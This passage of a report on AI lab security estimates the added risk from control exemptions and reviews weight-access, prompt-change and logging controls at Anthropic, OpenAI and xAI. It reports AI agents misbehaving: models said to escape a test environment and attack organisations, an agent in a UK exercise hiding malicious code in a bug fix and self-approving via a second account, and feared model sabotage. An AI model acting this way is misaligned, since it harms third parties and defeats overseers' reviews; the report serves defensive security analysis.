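Donelson and colleagues found that the link between control weaknesses and fraud came from weaknesses affecting a whole company, such as an ineffective internal audit department. Weaknesses confined to one account or process did not predict fraud, and only five of the frauds occurred in an area where the auditor had found a specific weakness. If AI labs are similar, an exemption from logging, which hides everything a person does, is more worrying than an exemption from one approval step.

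Donelson and colleagues found that weak controls predicted frauds under way while the weakness existed, but not later ones. This suggests that the weakness gave managers an opportunity to commit fraud, and that fixing it would have prevented some of the fraud. If weak controls were merely a sign of managers who would commit fraud under any controls, they should have predicted later frauds too.

### Outages at Google and misuse of access elsewhere

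Many failures of live systems are accidents, so fraud figures are a poor guide to them. Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod, its programme to stop engineers changing live systems directly, could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated.

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), two Google engineers, explained in their conference talk *Zero Touch Prod* how the company estimated the 13 per cent. Staff set criteria for the outages that the programme might address, examined a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of outages) and extrapolated to the rest. The figure is a share of outages "in scope", so the share of all Google's outages may be lower. Somebody also had to judge, after the event, whether a system that was not in use would have helped, and people who believe in a project tend to be generous in such judgements.

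The 13 per cent figure covers more than direct access, because the programme also adds software checks and limits on how fast a change can spread. Converting it into a relative risk would require knowing what share of changes engineers used to make directly.

The risk of an accident grows with the number of staff, as the risk of theft does. Czapiński and Wolafka calculated that if every engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has a chance of just under 1.4 per cent of causing at least one, and 1,400 engineers have a chance of more than 75 per cent.

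The best-known source on deliberate misuse is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which analyses more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches using information from almost a hundred contributors. Its "privilege misuse" category covers insiders who abuse access their employer gave them. It contains 766 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, between 3 and 4 per cent of the total. The share was 7 per cent in Verizon's 2025 report and 8 per cent in its 2024 report, but part of the decline comes from changes in who contributes data and how well they detect insiders.

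Despite the category's name, 54 per cent of the 89 breaches for which Verizon could classify the person responsible involved ordinary users rather than administrators. The most common motive was convenience, at 60 per cent, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Financial gain accounted for 33 per cent. Theft by people with privileged access is therefore only a small part of a small category, at least among the breaches that people noticed.

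Counting only insiders leaves out intruders who take over a powerful account. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary by the Center for Internet Security, reports that 83 per cent of incidents in which an attacker gained extra permissions did not exploit a software vulnerability. Attackers often used stolen logins, faulty settings or accounts with unnecessary access, so an exemption can lead to a breach even when its holder has done nothing wrong.

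In a separate set of data, Verizon also reports how many organisations had administrator accounts without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), which is very close to an exemption. On rented cloud infrastructure, 37 per cent of organisations had at least one such account. The figure was only 14 per cent on Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had recently suffered a wave of thefts through stolen accounts. Such exemptions are therefore common, and the lower Snowflake figure suggests that organisations can reduce them after a scare. But the figures are for organisations rather than accounts, and Verizon did not trace which organisations later had a breach.

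### From a share of failures to a relative risk

Let *s* be the share of failures that involved an exemption, and *q* the share of all activity that was exempt. The relative risk is

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The first bracket is the ratio of exempt failures to ordinary failures, and the second is the ratio of exempt activity to ordinary activity. If exempt activity were as risky as ordinary activity, the two ratios would be equal and the answer would be one. With *s* = 0.20, close to ACFE's figure for overrides, and *q* = 0.02, the formula gives 0.25 ÷ 0.0204, or about 12. If failures are rare, the odds of failure are also about 12 times as high for exempt activity.

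The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of activity that is exempt | Relative risk if 20% of failures involve an exemption |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 25 |
| 2% | 12 |
| 5% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.4 |

If the exempt share is known only to lie between 0.5 and 10 per cent, exempt activity could be anywhere from twice to fifty times as risky as other activity. If 40 per cent of activity were exempt, it would be safer than the rest. Uncertainty about *s* affects the estimate less. With the exempt share fixed at 2 per cent, raising *s* from 10 to 30 per cent raises the relative risk from about 5 to 21.

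The accounting research shows that a wrong guess about how common weaknesses are can greatly distort the estimate of risk. Auditors had flagged a weakness before 28 per cent of the frauds. Assuming that 2 per cent of companies had such a weakness would give a relative risk of 19, but the measured value was two or three. Far more than 2 per cent of companies had reported weaknesses. If a weakness went with an 80 or 90 per cent increase in fraud, roughly one company in six would have had one.

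The choice of unit can cause the same trouble even with perfect records. Alameda was a single account among all of FTX's customers, so the exempt share of accounts was close to zero, but the exempt share of the total amount that customers could borrow was enormous. A lab should use the unit that best matches the harm, which might be the number of copies made when the concern is weight theft and the number of requests answered when the concern is misuse of a model.

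### When the failure has never happened

No unauthorised nuclear detonation is known to have occurred, so there are no cases from which to calculate a share. It is still possible to work out how high the risk could be. If the chance is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of no detonation in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

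(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without an unauthorised detonation, so the upper bound on the risk is about 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. That would mean one unauthorised detonation every 27 years on average. The true risk may well be a thousand times lower, but the clean record alone is not enough to establish that. Confidence in weapons custody has to come from the design and testing of the locks and procedures. The record also reflects the combined effect of every safeguard, so it cannot be used to isolate the contribution of the two-person rule.

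Counting weapon-years instead of years gives a smaller bound, but the overall risk is the same. With an average of 25,000 weapons, the record would cover about 2 million weapon-years, and the bound would be about 1.5 in a million per weapon per year. Multiplying that by 25,000 weapons gives 3.7 per cent a year again.

Three years without a known theft of weights tell a lab very little about its risk. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the chance of a theft is still 63 per cent a year. To show from its record alone that the annual risk was below one in a thousand, the lab would need about 3,000 years without a theft. It would also need to be sure of noticing a theft, which is much harder than noticing a nuclear explosion.

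The rule is more useful for actions that people repeat often. Suppose someone applies to renew an exemption and points out that they have used it 30 times without a problem. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/30, so the record is compatible with a failure in one use out of ten. After 3,000 uses without a problem, the bound falls to one in a thousand, which may be low enough for restarting a server but would be alarming for copying weights.

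### Why the counts mislead

Every set of cases contains only detected failures, and failures by people with exemptions are often harder to detect. In ACFE's survey, tips revealed 43 per cent of frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An engineer whose actions skip both approval and logging has fewer colleagues who can notice a problem. If failures in exempt activity are detected half as often as other failures, the true relative risk is twice the measured one, and the 12 in the example becomes about 25.

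The riskiness of exempt work, by contrast, inflates the measured number. Organisations tend to exempt people with dangerous jobs, such as on-call engineers, who change systems that are already failing. If their changes would fail four times as often as ordinary ones even with a second approver, the exemption accounts for only a threefold increase within the 12-fold difference. Abolishing it would still leave their changes failing four times as often as ordinary ones, and might increase the risk if a slower response let the original fault spread.

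With both corrections, the 12 becomes about 6. The corrections are invented, though, and different guesses could give 2 or 40.

Hindsight can also inflate the share of failures that seem to involve an exemption, because investigators search for weaknesses after a disaster and will find some in any large organisation. Donelson and colleagues cite a finding that 88 per cent of fraud-related corrections to company accounts were followed by the disclosure of a material weakness. In their own study, auditors had reported a weakness before only 28 per cent of the frauds. The two samples differ, but hindsight probably explains much of the gap. Case histories such as Barings and Société Générale have the same defect, since people study them because they failed and don't write inquiry reports on banks where one person held too many duties but behaved well.

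The opposite problem can arise when a weakness known in advance attracts investigators, who then discover frauds they would have missed elsewhere. Donelson and colleagues tested for this by excluding frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the disclosed weakness, and by allowing for extra work by the auditors in the following year. The link between weak controls and fraud remained. They also scored each company on signs of manipulation in its accounts, which does not depend on anyone discovering a fraud, and the companies with weak controls scored worse. Extra detection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although tests like these cannot rule out that it explains some of it.

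### A defensible order of magnitude

The evidence suggests that failure is several times as likely with an exemption as without one, but it doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. An estimate of two to three times has the best support, because the researchers knew how many companies had reported weaknesses and how many had not. However, it comes from financial reporting two decades ago, and most material weaknesses are milder than letting one person act alone and unrecorded. Ten times is a reasonable working assumption for a rare exemption whose holder is poorly monitored. A claim of a hundred times would need unusual evidence. For example, if a fifth of failures involved exemptions, the claim would be true only if about a quarter of one per cent of activity were exempt.

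The published shares of failures range from 3 or 4 per cent for insider misuse to 28 per cent for frauds that followed a reported weakness. The figures for Google's outages and ACFE's overrides fall in between. These shares measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless. The evidence doesn't support even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the chance that a particular exemption will lead to a failure. The 2.5 per cent figure from accounting applies to a whole company over several years, and a company may have one weakness or dozens.

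No AI lab appears to publish how many exemptions it grants, so outsiders cannot calculate how often exemptions lead to failure. Anthropic's account of the 133 million exchanges that bypassed its classifiers is a rare count of exempt traffic, but it covers one accidental gap, not exemptions the company chose to grant.

A lab could do the calculation privately if it recorded, for every change or access, whether an exemption applied at the time. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend tracking how many people have direct access to live systems and how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Even then, the lab's estimate would be imprecise for years. If a lab had ten serious failures, two of them under exemptions, and knew that exactly 2 per cent of its activity was exempt, its best estimate of the relative risk would be 12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3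 to 61.

An approver therefore has to judge most applications by the worst act the exemption would permit. Saving time may justify a tenfold increase in a small risk when somebody restarts a server alone, but even a doubling is hard to justify when somebody could copy a model's weights alone.

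## Controlling who can reach model weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is one of the more detailed public accounts of how a lab protects its weights from theft. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for the safeguards around models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to reach ASL-3.

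### One request, step by step

An engineer who has to convert a finished model to run on a new kind of chip should have no access to its weights by default. Standing access would let anyone who stole her login copy the model at any hour, and nobody would have a reason to ask what she was doing. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) aimed to remove persistent, high-privilege access and grant only temporary access with the fewest permissions the work needs.

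Dana therefore files a request. Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, she has to give a reason and prove her identity with a physical security key connected to her laptop. A second person has to approve each request when she makes it, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The approver needs to see which model Dana wants, what command she will run and where the output will go. Converting a model means reading the weights from a cluster and writing the new version back to it. If the destination is a storage account that nobody recognises, the approver should refuse. An approver who sees only Dana's name and the words "chip conversion" cannot tell whether the weights will stay on the cluster.

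Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten notable controls on model weights. They protect much better against an outsider who has the password of an employee with access to the weights than against that employee.

| Control | Outsider with a stolen password | Employee with approved access |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Has to fool another person | Needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague |
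| Hardware security key | Cannot log in without the key | No effect |
| Approved devices and network locations | Cannot work from their own machine | Little effect at the office |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Loses access within an hour | A nuisance |
| Approved software only on staff devices | Cannot easily run hostile programs | Has to steal with ordinary tools |
| Separate networks | Cannot easily move in from a less sensitive system | Little effect once inside |
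| Block on writing weights to outside storage | Cannot copy directly to a private account | The same |
| Limit on outgoing data | Has to copy slowly | The same |
| Central monitoring | May trigger an alert | May trigger an alert, if the activity looks unusual |

Dana is authorized to have the key, the laptop and the network connection. The second approver, the storage block, the data limit and the monitoring are the main controls that restrain her, so a reviewer worried about insiders should examine those four first.

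Dana could also get around the request system by adding a line to a program that already has permission to read the weights, so that it sends a copy elsewhere. The October 2024 plans therefore called for mandatory review of production code as well as approval for access. By May 2025 Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, along with cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. It also used Claude to help review routine changes. A reviewer should ask which changes don't get the additional review, since a one-line change is enough to send out a copy of the weights.

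### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte" models, and limiting the speed of outgoing data makes files that large slow to steal. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A thief might shorten that time by first storing the weights at lower precision, which can shrink a model to a quarter of its size and often leaves it working nearly as well.

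| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a version a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |

At the lowest limit, the security team has days to notice. At the highest, Dana could finish before lunch.

A lab that serves customers can lower its limit on outbound data only so far, because the model's answers also have to leave the network. A cluster that writes a million words a second sends out about 50 megabits a second of plain text, enough to hide a slow theft of the weights. It would help to set a separate limit for each machine and block every destination the machine has no reason to contact. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough "over time". It also said it might eventually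 have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Staff who can raise the limit should not also be able to request the weights. Otherwise, one engineer could get a colleague's approval for ordinary work, raise the limit for an evening, and then lower it again. Staff who run the monitoring should not be able to request the weights either.

### Research tools and decoy files

Most researchers need to run a model, and many need to study what happens inside it, but few need the file containing its weights. A research tool can hold the weights on a protected server, accept an experiment and return only the results. The October 2024 plans included tools of this kind, which work "without direct access to model weights". The tool has to restrict what it returns, because a researcher who could request any weight could copy all of them by requesting a few million at a time.

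An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 showed the difference between using a model and holding its weights. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organisations. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to rud.is, but never reached the weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would not have stopped the contractors from using the model if they had copied the weights.

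Decoys catch people looking for weights they have no reason to touch. A lab stores a worthless file that looks like a model and sets an alarm on it. Since nobody has legitimate work to do with the file, a single attempt to open it deserves investigation, whereas an alarm on the real weights would go off every time authorized staff used them. Anthropic planned to install fake weights in 2024, and in May 2025 it confirmed that it uses decoys but did not specify what kind. Decoys work only on people who do not know which files are fake, so the few employees who know should not be able to request the real weights.

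Anthropic has not claimed that its controls apply without exception. Its May 2025 account lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, but does not state how many exceptions and bypasses exist. In the February 2026 report, the company redacted some text about the second approver. In the August report, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, as rud.is noted. Redaction is reasonable because a published list of bypasses would help thieves, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the rule covers everybody.

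Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The company previously had to share them with all regular-clearance staff, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was very sensitive. Outside reviewers also receive a nearly unredacted copy if the report covers the most capable class of model and the redactions are significant.

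### RAND's levels and what other labs have published

Labs most often cite a scale for this kind of security from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024, RAND defined five levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations.

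Anthropic's ASL numbers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, are a separate scale from RAND's levels. RAND's level 3 covers threats from insiders, but ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access.

Other labs have described their arrangements more briefly. In June 2024 OpenAI said that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, that it could make such permissions temporary, and that its research network let data out only to listed destinations. These controls are close to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework assigned a RAND security level to each dangerous capability, from level 2 up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but did not explain how the company would restrict its own staff. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to let only a small number of experts access its riskiest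 models. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave goals rather than a procedure that a reviewer could test, and none of the four companies disclosed how many people could reach the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Companies revise these documents often, so comparisons should start with the current versions.

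### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders those protections had to stop. Its earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, which the company described as a minor revision to a footnote.

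The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a careless engineer who can file an access request counts as sophisticated. A skilled hacker in the marketing department who has no such access is a basic insider, whom the standard does cover. Dana is a sophisticated insider even on days when she doesn't request access.

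This exclusion limits the standard's scope but does not exempt Dana from the controls, so she still needs her key and her second approver. However, Anthropic designed its two-party system to guard against the people the standard excludes, so the company could meet the standard even if that system worked badly against them.

Anthropic explains its reasons in the changelog of its current policy. It thought mass-casualty weapons became a danger mainly when many people could use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to make this possible than theft. It did not think the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model would change the risk much. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. With these, Anthropic mainly feared that the model itself would sabotage the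 company's work, which requires no theft.

Critics disputed both the reasoning and the timing. One argued that people might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then pass it on, so it could still reach dangerous users. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The same critic noted that outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the standard does not have to withstand an employee with access, it is unlikely to withstand a criminal using that employee's login.

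That last objection is the strongest, although it has a partial answer. Requiring a hardware key and an approved laptop can stop a criminal who has only Dana's password, but it does much less against one who has taken control of her laptop while she is logged in.

Anthropic loosened the requirement days before it had to meet it, which led the critic to suspect that the company had found it could not meet the old standard. The question is reasonable, but there is no proof. Anthropic might, for instance, have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Nobody outside the company could check.

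### Fifty people or three thousand

The importance of the exclusion depends on how many people it covers, which the critics and the company disagreed about. Later in 2025 another critic pointed out that Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. If an executive at one of those companies ordered such a team to extract the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines.

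An Anthropic employee replied that the May change put this threat outside the policy because the people involved would count as insiders. The critic and others the critic had asked had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, and had guessed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people. The critic estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people under the broader reading.

The staff member did not accept the larger figure. They doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to weights, and believed that more people who met the definition worked inside Anthropic than outside. They had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the footnote instead referred to access to *systems that process* weights. The two wordings give very different counts, because a technician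 may be able to open a server without permission to read anything on it.

People also disagreed about whether such a technician could steal the weights. A defender of the cloud companies said that Amazon employees have no way to read a customer's data on its servers, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that people with unlimited time alone with a machine have often defeated such protections. Anthropic's deputy head of security said that the company also applies ASL-3 in its cloud environments, but could not discuss individual partners.

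Neither headcount comes from Anthropic's records. The company's definition of sophisticated insiders has also remained unsettled. Its February 2026 report described them in one passage as people with persistent access, but a footnote on the next page also included anyone who could request temporary access. If Anthropic has removed persistent access, the first definition covers hardly anyone, while the second covers everyone who uses the request system.

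### What the headcount does to the risk

If each person with access again has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* people tries is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

For 75 people, the middle of the smaller estimate, the chance of at least one would-be thief is about 7 per cent a year. For 2,500 people it is about 92 per cent, with two or three would-be thieves expected each year.

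A second approver lowers both figures. Like the earlier calculation for weapons custodians, the table assumes that one failure in ten has a cause that makes both people fail.

| People with access | No second approver | Approver accepts half of requests unread | Attentive approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 75% | 22% |

Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights from 2,500 to 75 leaves a risk of 7 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if all 2,500 keep access but have an attentive approver. A lab should do both, but it should probably first fund the research tools that allow it to cut access.

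A larger pool of approvers also makes it easier for a thief to find an accomplice. The chance that at least two people are willing to steal in the same year is about 0.3 per cent among 75 people and about 71 per cent among 2,500. If anyone in the larger group can approve a request, a patient thief can sound out many colleagues. A lab can limit this risk by having the system choose the approver from a small group.

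Nobody has measured the 1 in 1,000 figure, and it may be far too high for well-paid employees who passed a background check. At 1 in 100,000, the risk without an approver falls to less than 0.1 per cent for 75 people and 2.5 per cent for 2,500. The risk for the larger group is still about 33 times as high, because when probabilities are small, the total risk is nearly proportional to the number of people. The calculation includes attempts that no approver stops but that the limits on outgoing data might still block.

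Anthropic's claim that a small number of employees does not much affect the risk is therefore plausible if the number is 75, but hard to defend if it is 2,500. The company could settle most of the argument by publishing a rough count of these employees, which would help a thief very little.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders, but its explanation has changed. In 2025 it said the threat did not warrant protection against them. In its February 2026 report, it said that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The August report also excludes them, and in it Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets that bar, according to rud.is.

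In its newer explanation, Anthropic acknowledges that it expects theft to become more attractive. As it verifies customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers, people who want a model without safeguards have fewer other ways to get one. That weakens the 2025 argument, which relied on jailbreaks being easier than theft.

Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends guarding against insiders up to the chief executive and having security roughly at RAND's level 4. The company does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. At that stage, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and by other AI systems.

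Logging would be a real improvement because it would cover Dana as well as strangers. But logging only detects copying, so an alert would have to arrive before the copy was complete for anyone to stop it.

### The recording device and the shared code at OpenAI

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. He had worked at OpenAI since July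 2025.

These are allegations, and the charge does not involve weights. If they are true, they show an insider seeking access to executives' conversations about research and strategy, which weight controls do not protect. Requiring a second approver for file access would not prevent someone from recording those conversations with a microphone. The relevant control would be regular office searches for hidden devices, which Anthropic included in its 2024 plans.

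The arrest prompted former employees to talk about older concerns. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that staff had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone who could read the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

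OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain the weights or critical details of its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive work. One source told Reuters that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security.

If the reply is accurate, wide access to code did not mean wide access to weights. But a thief could learn from the code where the weights are and which programs read them. The code can also be valuable in itself, because a rival who learned how OpenAI trains a model might not need to steal one.

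In 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into the same repository from outside. According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, they started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository through one employee's coding agent, all in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped. No one has reported that they reached any weights, but they used an employee's access to act as insiders, which critics of Anthropic's exclusion had warned could happen.

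### Whether security costs too much speed

The main objection to these controls is that they slow research, and a lab that is delayed can fall behind its competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar choice. When two employees warned executives about the security of model tests, the executives said the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. Some of the models later escaped the test environment and attacked other organisations.

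Strict security can slow research considerably. If a second person had to read every command that touched the weights, and the machines had no internet connection, researchers would spend much of their day waiting and moving files by hand. A lab that adopted these measures alone might fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gives a version of this argument for recommending its strictest measures to the industry instead of promising to adopt them itself. It argues that if it adopted them alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

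Ordinary two-party approval takes much less staff time. Suppose each person on the access list makes two requests a week, and each request takes 25 minutes of the two people's combined time. For 75 people, that is about 63 hours a week, or fewer than two full-time jobs. For 2,500 people, it is about 2,080 hours, or 52 full-time jobs. Approval time and the risk of theft both rise with the length of the list, so a lab can reduce both by moving researchers to tools that don't give them direct access. Building the tools takes engineers away from other work at first, and some experiments will not fit them.

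Besides taking up working hours, approvals can delay work, and an engineer whose approver is asleep may lose a day. Approvers in several time zones would prevent most of these delays. Anthropic said in 2025 that its extra code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers. This was the company's own judgement and it gave no figures, but it was competing at the frontier at the time.

Some people doubt that strong weight security is desirable. They argue that if rivals can steal a model, a company has less reason to spend billions racing to build one, and that governments could inspect a stolen copy for dangers its developer had hidden. Theft is a poor substitute for inspection, because the thief decides who gets the copy and the copy comes without the developer's safeguards.

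The objection that approvals slow work justifies letting researchers run experiments through protected tools without asking anyone, but not letting an engineer copy the weights out of the protected environment alone. Few people need to copy them out, the need is seldom urgent, and waiting an hour for a colleague does far less harm than losing the model.

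## Controlling changes to live systems and their safeguards

Few people at a lab ever need to copy model weights, but somebody changes a live system almost every day. An engineer might reword a system prompt, swap in a newer model, adjust a blocking classifier, or reduce logging to save disk space. Such a change can affect millions of people within minutes, but unlike a theft of weights, it is usually reversible. A lab can therefore use a quicker procedure for these changes than for copying weights, provided that nobody can skip it and somebody monitors for problems.

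### Who does what in one change

Somebody proposes a change, somebody reviews it, a person or program releases it, and somebody monitors the effects. The table below is adapted from how banks divide duties for payments.

| Change | Proposes | Reviews | Releases | Watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Product engineer | Someone on another team who understands how wording affects answers | Release software, after checking the approval | On-call engineer |
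| Model version | Deployment team | Safeguards staff, with test results for that exact version | Release software, to a few users first | On-call engineer and safeguards staff |
| Blocking classifier, or an exemption from it | Safeguards engineer, or the team that wants the exemption | A safeguards specialist who gains nothing from the change | Release software | Security staff, using logs the proposer cannot edit |
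| Log setting | Owner of the system that produces the log | Security staff and an investigator who uses the log | Logging team | Internal audit, using a separate record of log changes |

The person who proposes a change should not also review, release or monitor it. The reviewer can also do the monitoring, so a small team can manage with two people and a program that releases the change.

If engineers can change a prompt directly in the live system, they can skip review. The release program should therefore store a fingerprint of the approved text and reject any text that does not match it. Similarly, Anthropic planned in October 2024 to define all new production infrastructure in code before it went live and to have the security team review changes to it.

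The reviewer needs to see the whole prompt as the model will receive it, because software often assembles a prompt from several pieces. The reviewer also needs to see the model's answers to the same questions under the old and new prompts, since one added sentence can change answers on subjects it doesn't mention.

Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage from faults the reviewer misses. Suppose a product answers 10 million requests a day and a new prompt causes one harmful answer in a thousand. A full release would produce about 10,000 harmful answers in a day. Releasing it to 1 per cent of traffic for an hour would produce about four, with a 98 per cent chance of at least one. Whoever monitors the trial still has to recognise a harmful answer, and an hour's trial would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million answers.

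If something goes wrong, the watcher can act alone to restore the previous approved version, as in other emergencies. Writing a new fix should take two people, because nobody has reviewed it and tired engineers make mistakes at night.

An AI agent that controls two accounts can get around a rule requiring two people to approve a change. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which one agent attacked a real public software project. According to rud.is, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A release program that counted accounts would have accepted that approval. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would have made the approval much harder to fake.

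A lab may also use a model as the reviewer. Anthropic has automated the review of infrastructure code before it merges, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the company's August 2026 report that humans no longer do most of its internal code reviews. That may be unavoidable for ordinary code because agents write so much of it. Changes to prompts, classifiers and log settings are far fewer, so a lab can keep a human reviewer for those.

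### Two prompt changes at xAI

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore certain sources about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company, and xAI reversed it. The employee could do this only because the release process let one person change the prompt without anyone else's approval, although Babuschkin attributed the mistake to the employee not yet having absorbed the company's culture.

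Less than three months later it happened again. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours. xAI said publicly that the change had violated its policies and circumvented its code review. So by May the company had a review process, but a person could still release a prompt without using it.

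xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The new checks address the cause directly. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad prompt, though only after it is live, and it covers only the text the company publishes. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages over about 16 hours, which xAI blamed on a code change that had brought old instructions back into use. A reviewer who read only the published prompt would have missed them.

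### Why the log needs a different owner

An employee who benefits from an exemption should not control the log that records its use. A dishonest employee could delete the evidence, and honest employees have conflicts of interest too. For example, a researcher whose experiment fills a disk with log entries has a good reason to turn logging off and little reason to think about who reads the entries.

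Separate control also protects against accidents. If one setting turns off both a classifier and its log, reviewers receive no flags and can't tell whether the classifier has stopped working or users are behaving perfectly. If the settings are separate, the classifier's flags still reach the log when its blocking is switched off, and somebody may notice that the system answered flagged requests.

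The logging team should run the log on a system that neither the exempt staff nor the staff who grant exemptions can change. Members of the logging team should not be able to grant or hold exemptions. Every day, a program should test each route by which people reach the model by sending a harmless request that the classifier is known to flag. If any of these flags does not appear in the log within an hour, the program should alert security.

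Some work needs to be confidential, such as a lawyer's questions about a dispute with an employee. The lab can usually protect this work by encrypting the recorded contents and requiring two people to open them, while still logging who used which model and when. This leaves a much smaller gap in the record than logging nothing.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers at Anthropic

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 users of its human feedback platforms. The same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so none of these users' 133 million exchanges could alert the people who review flags.

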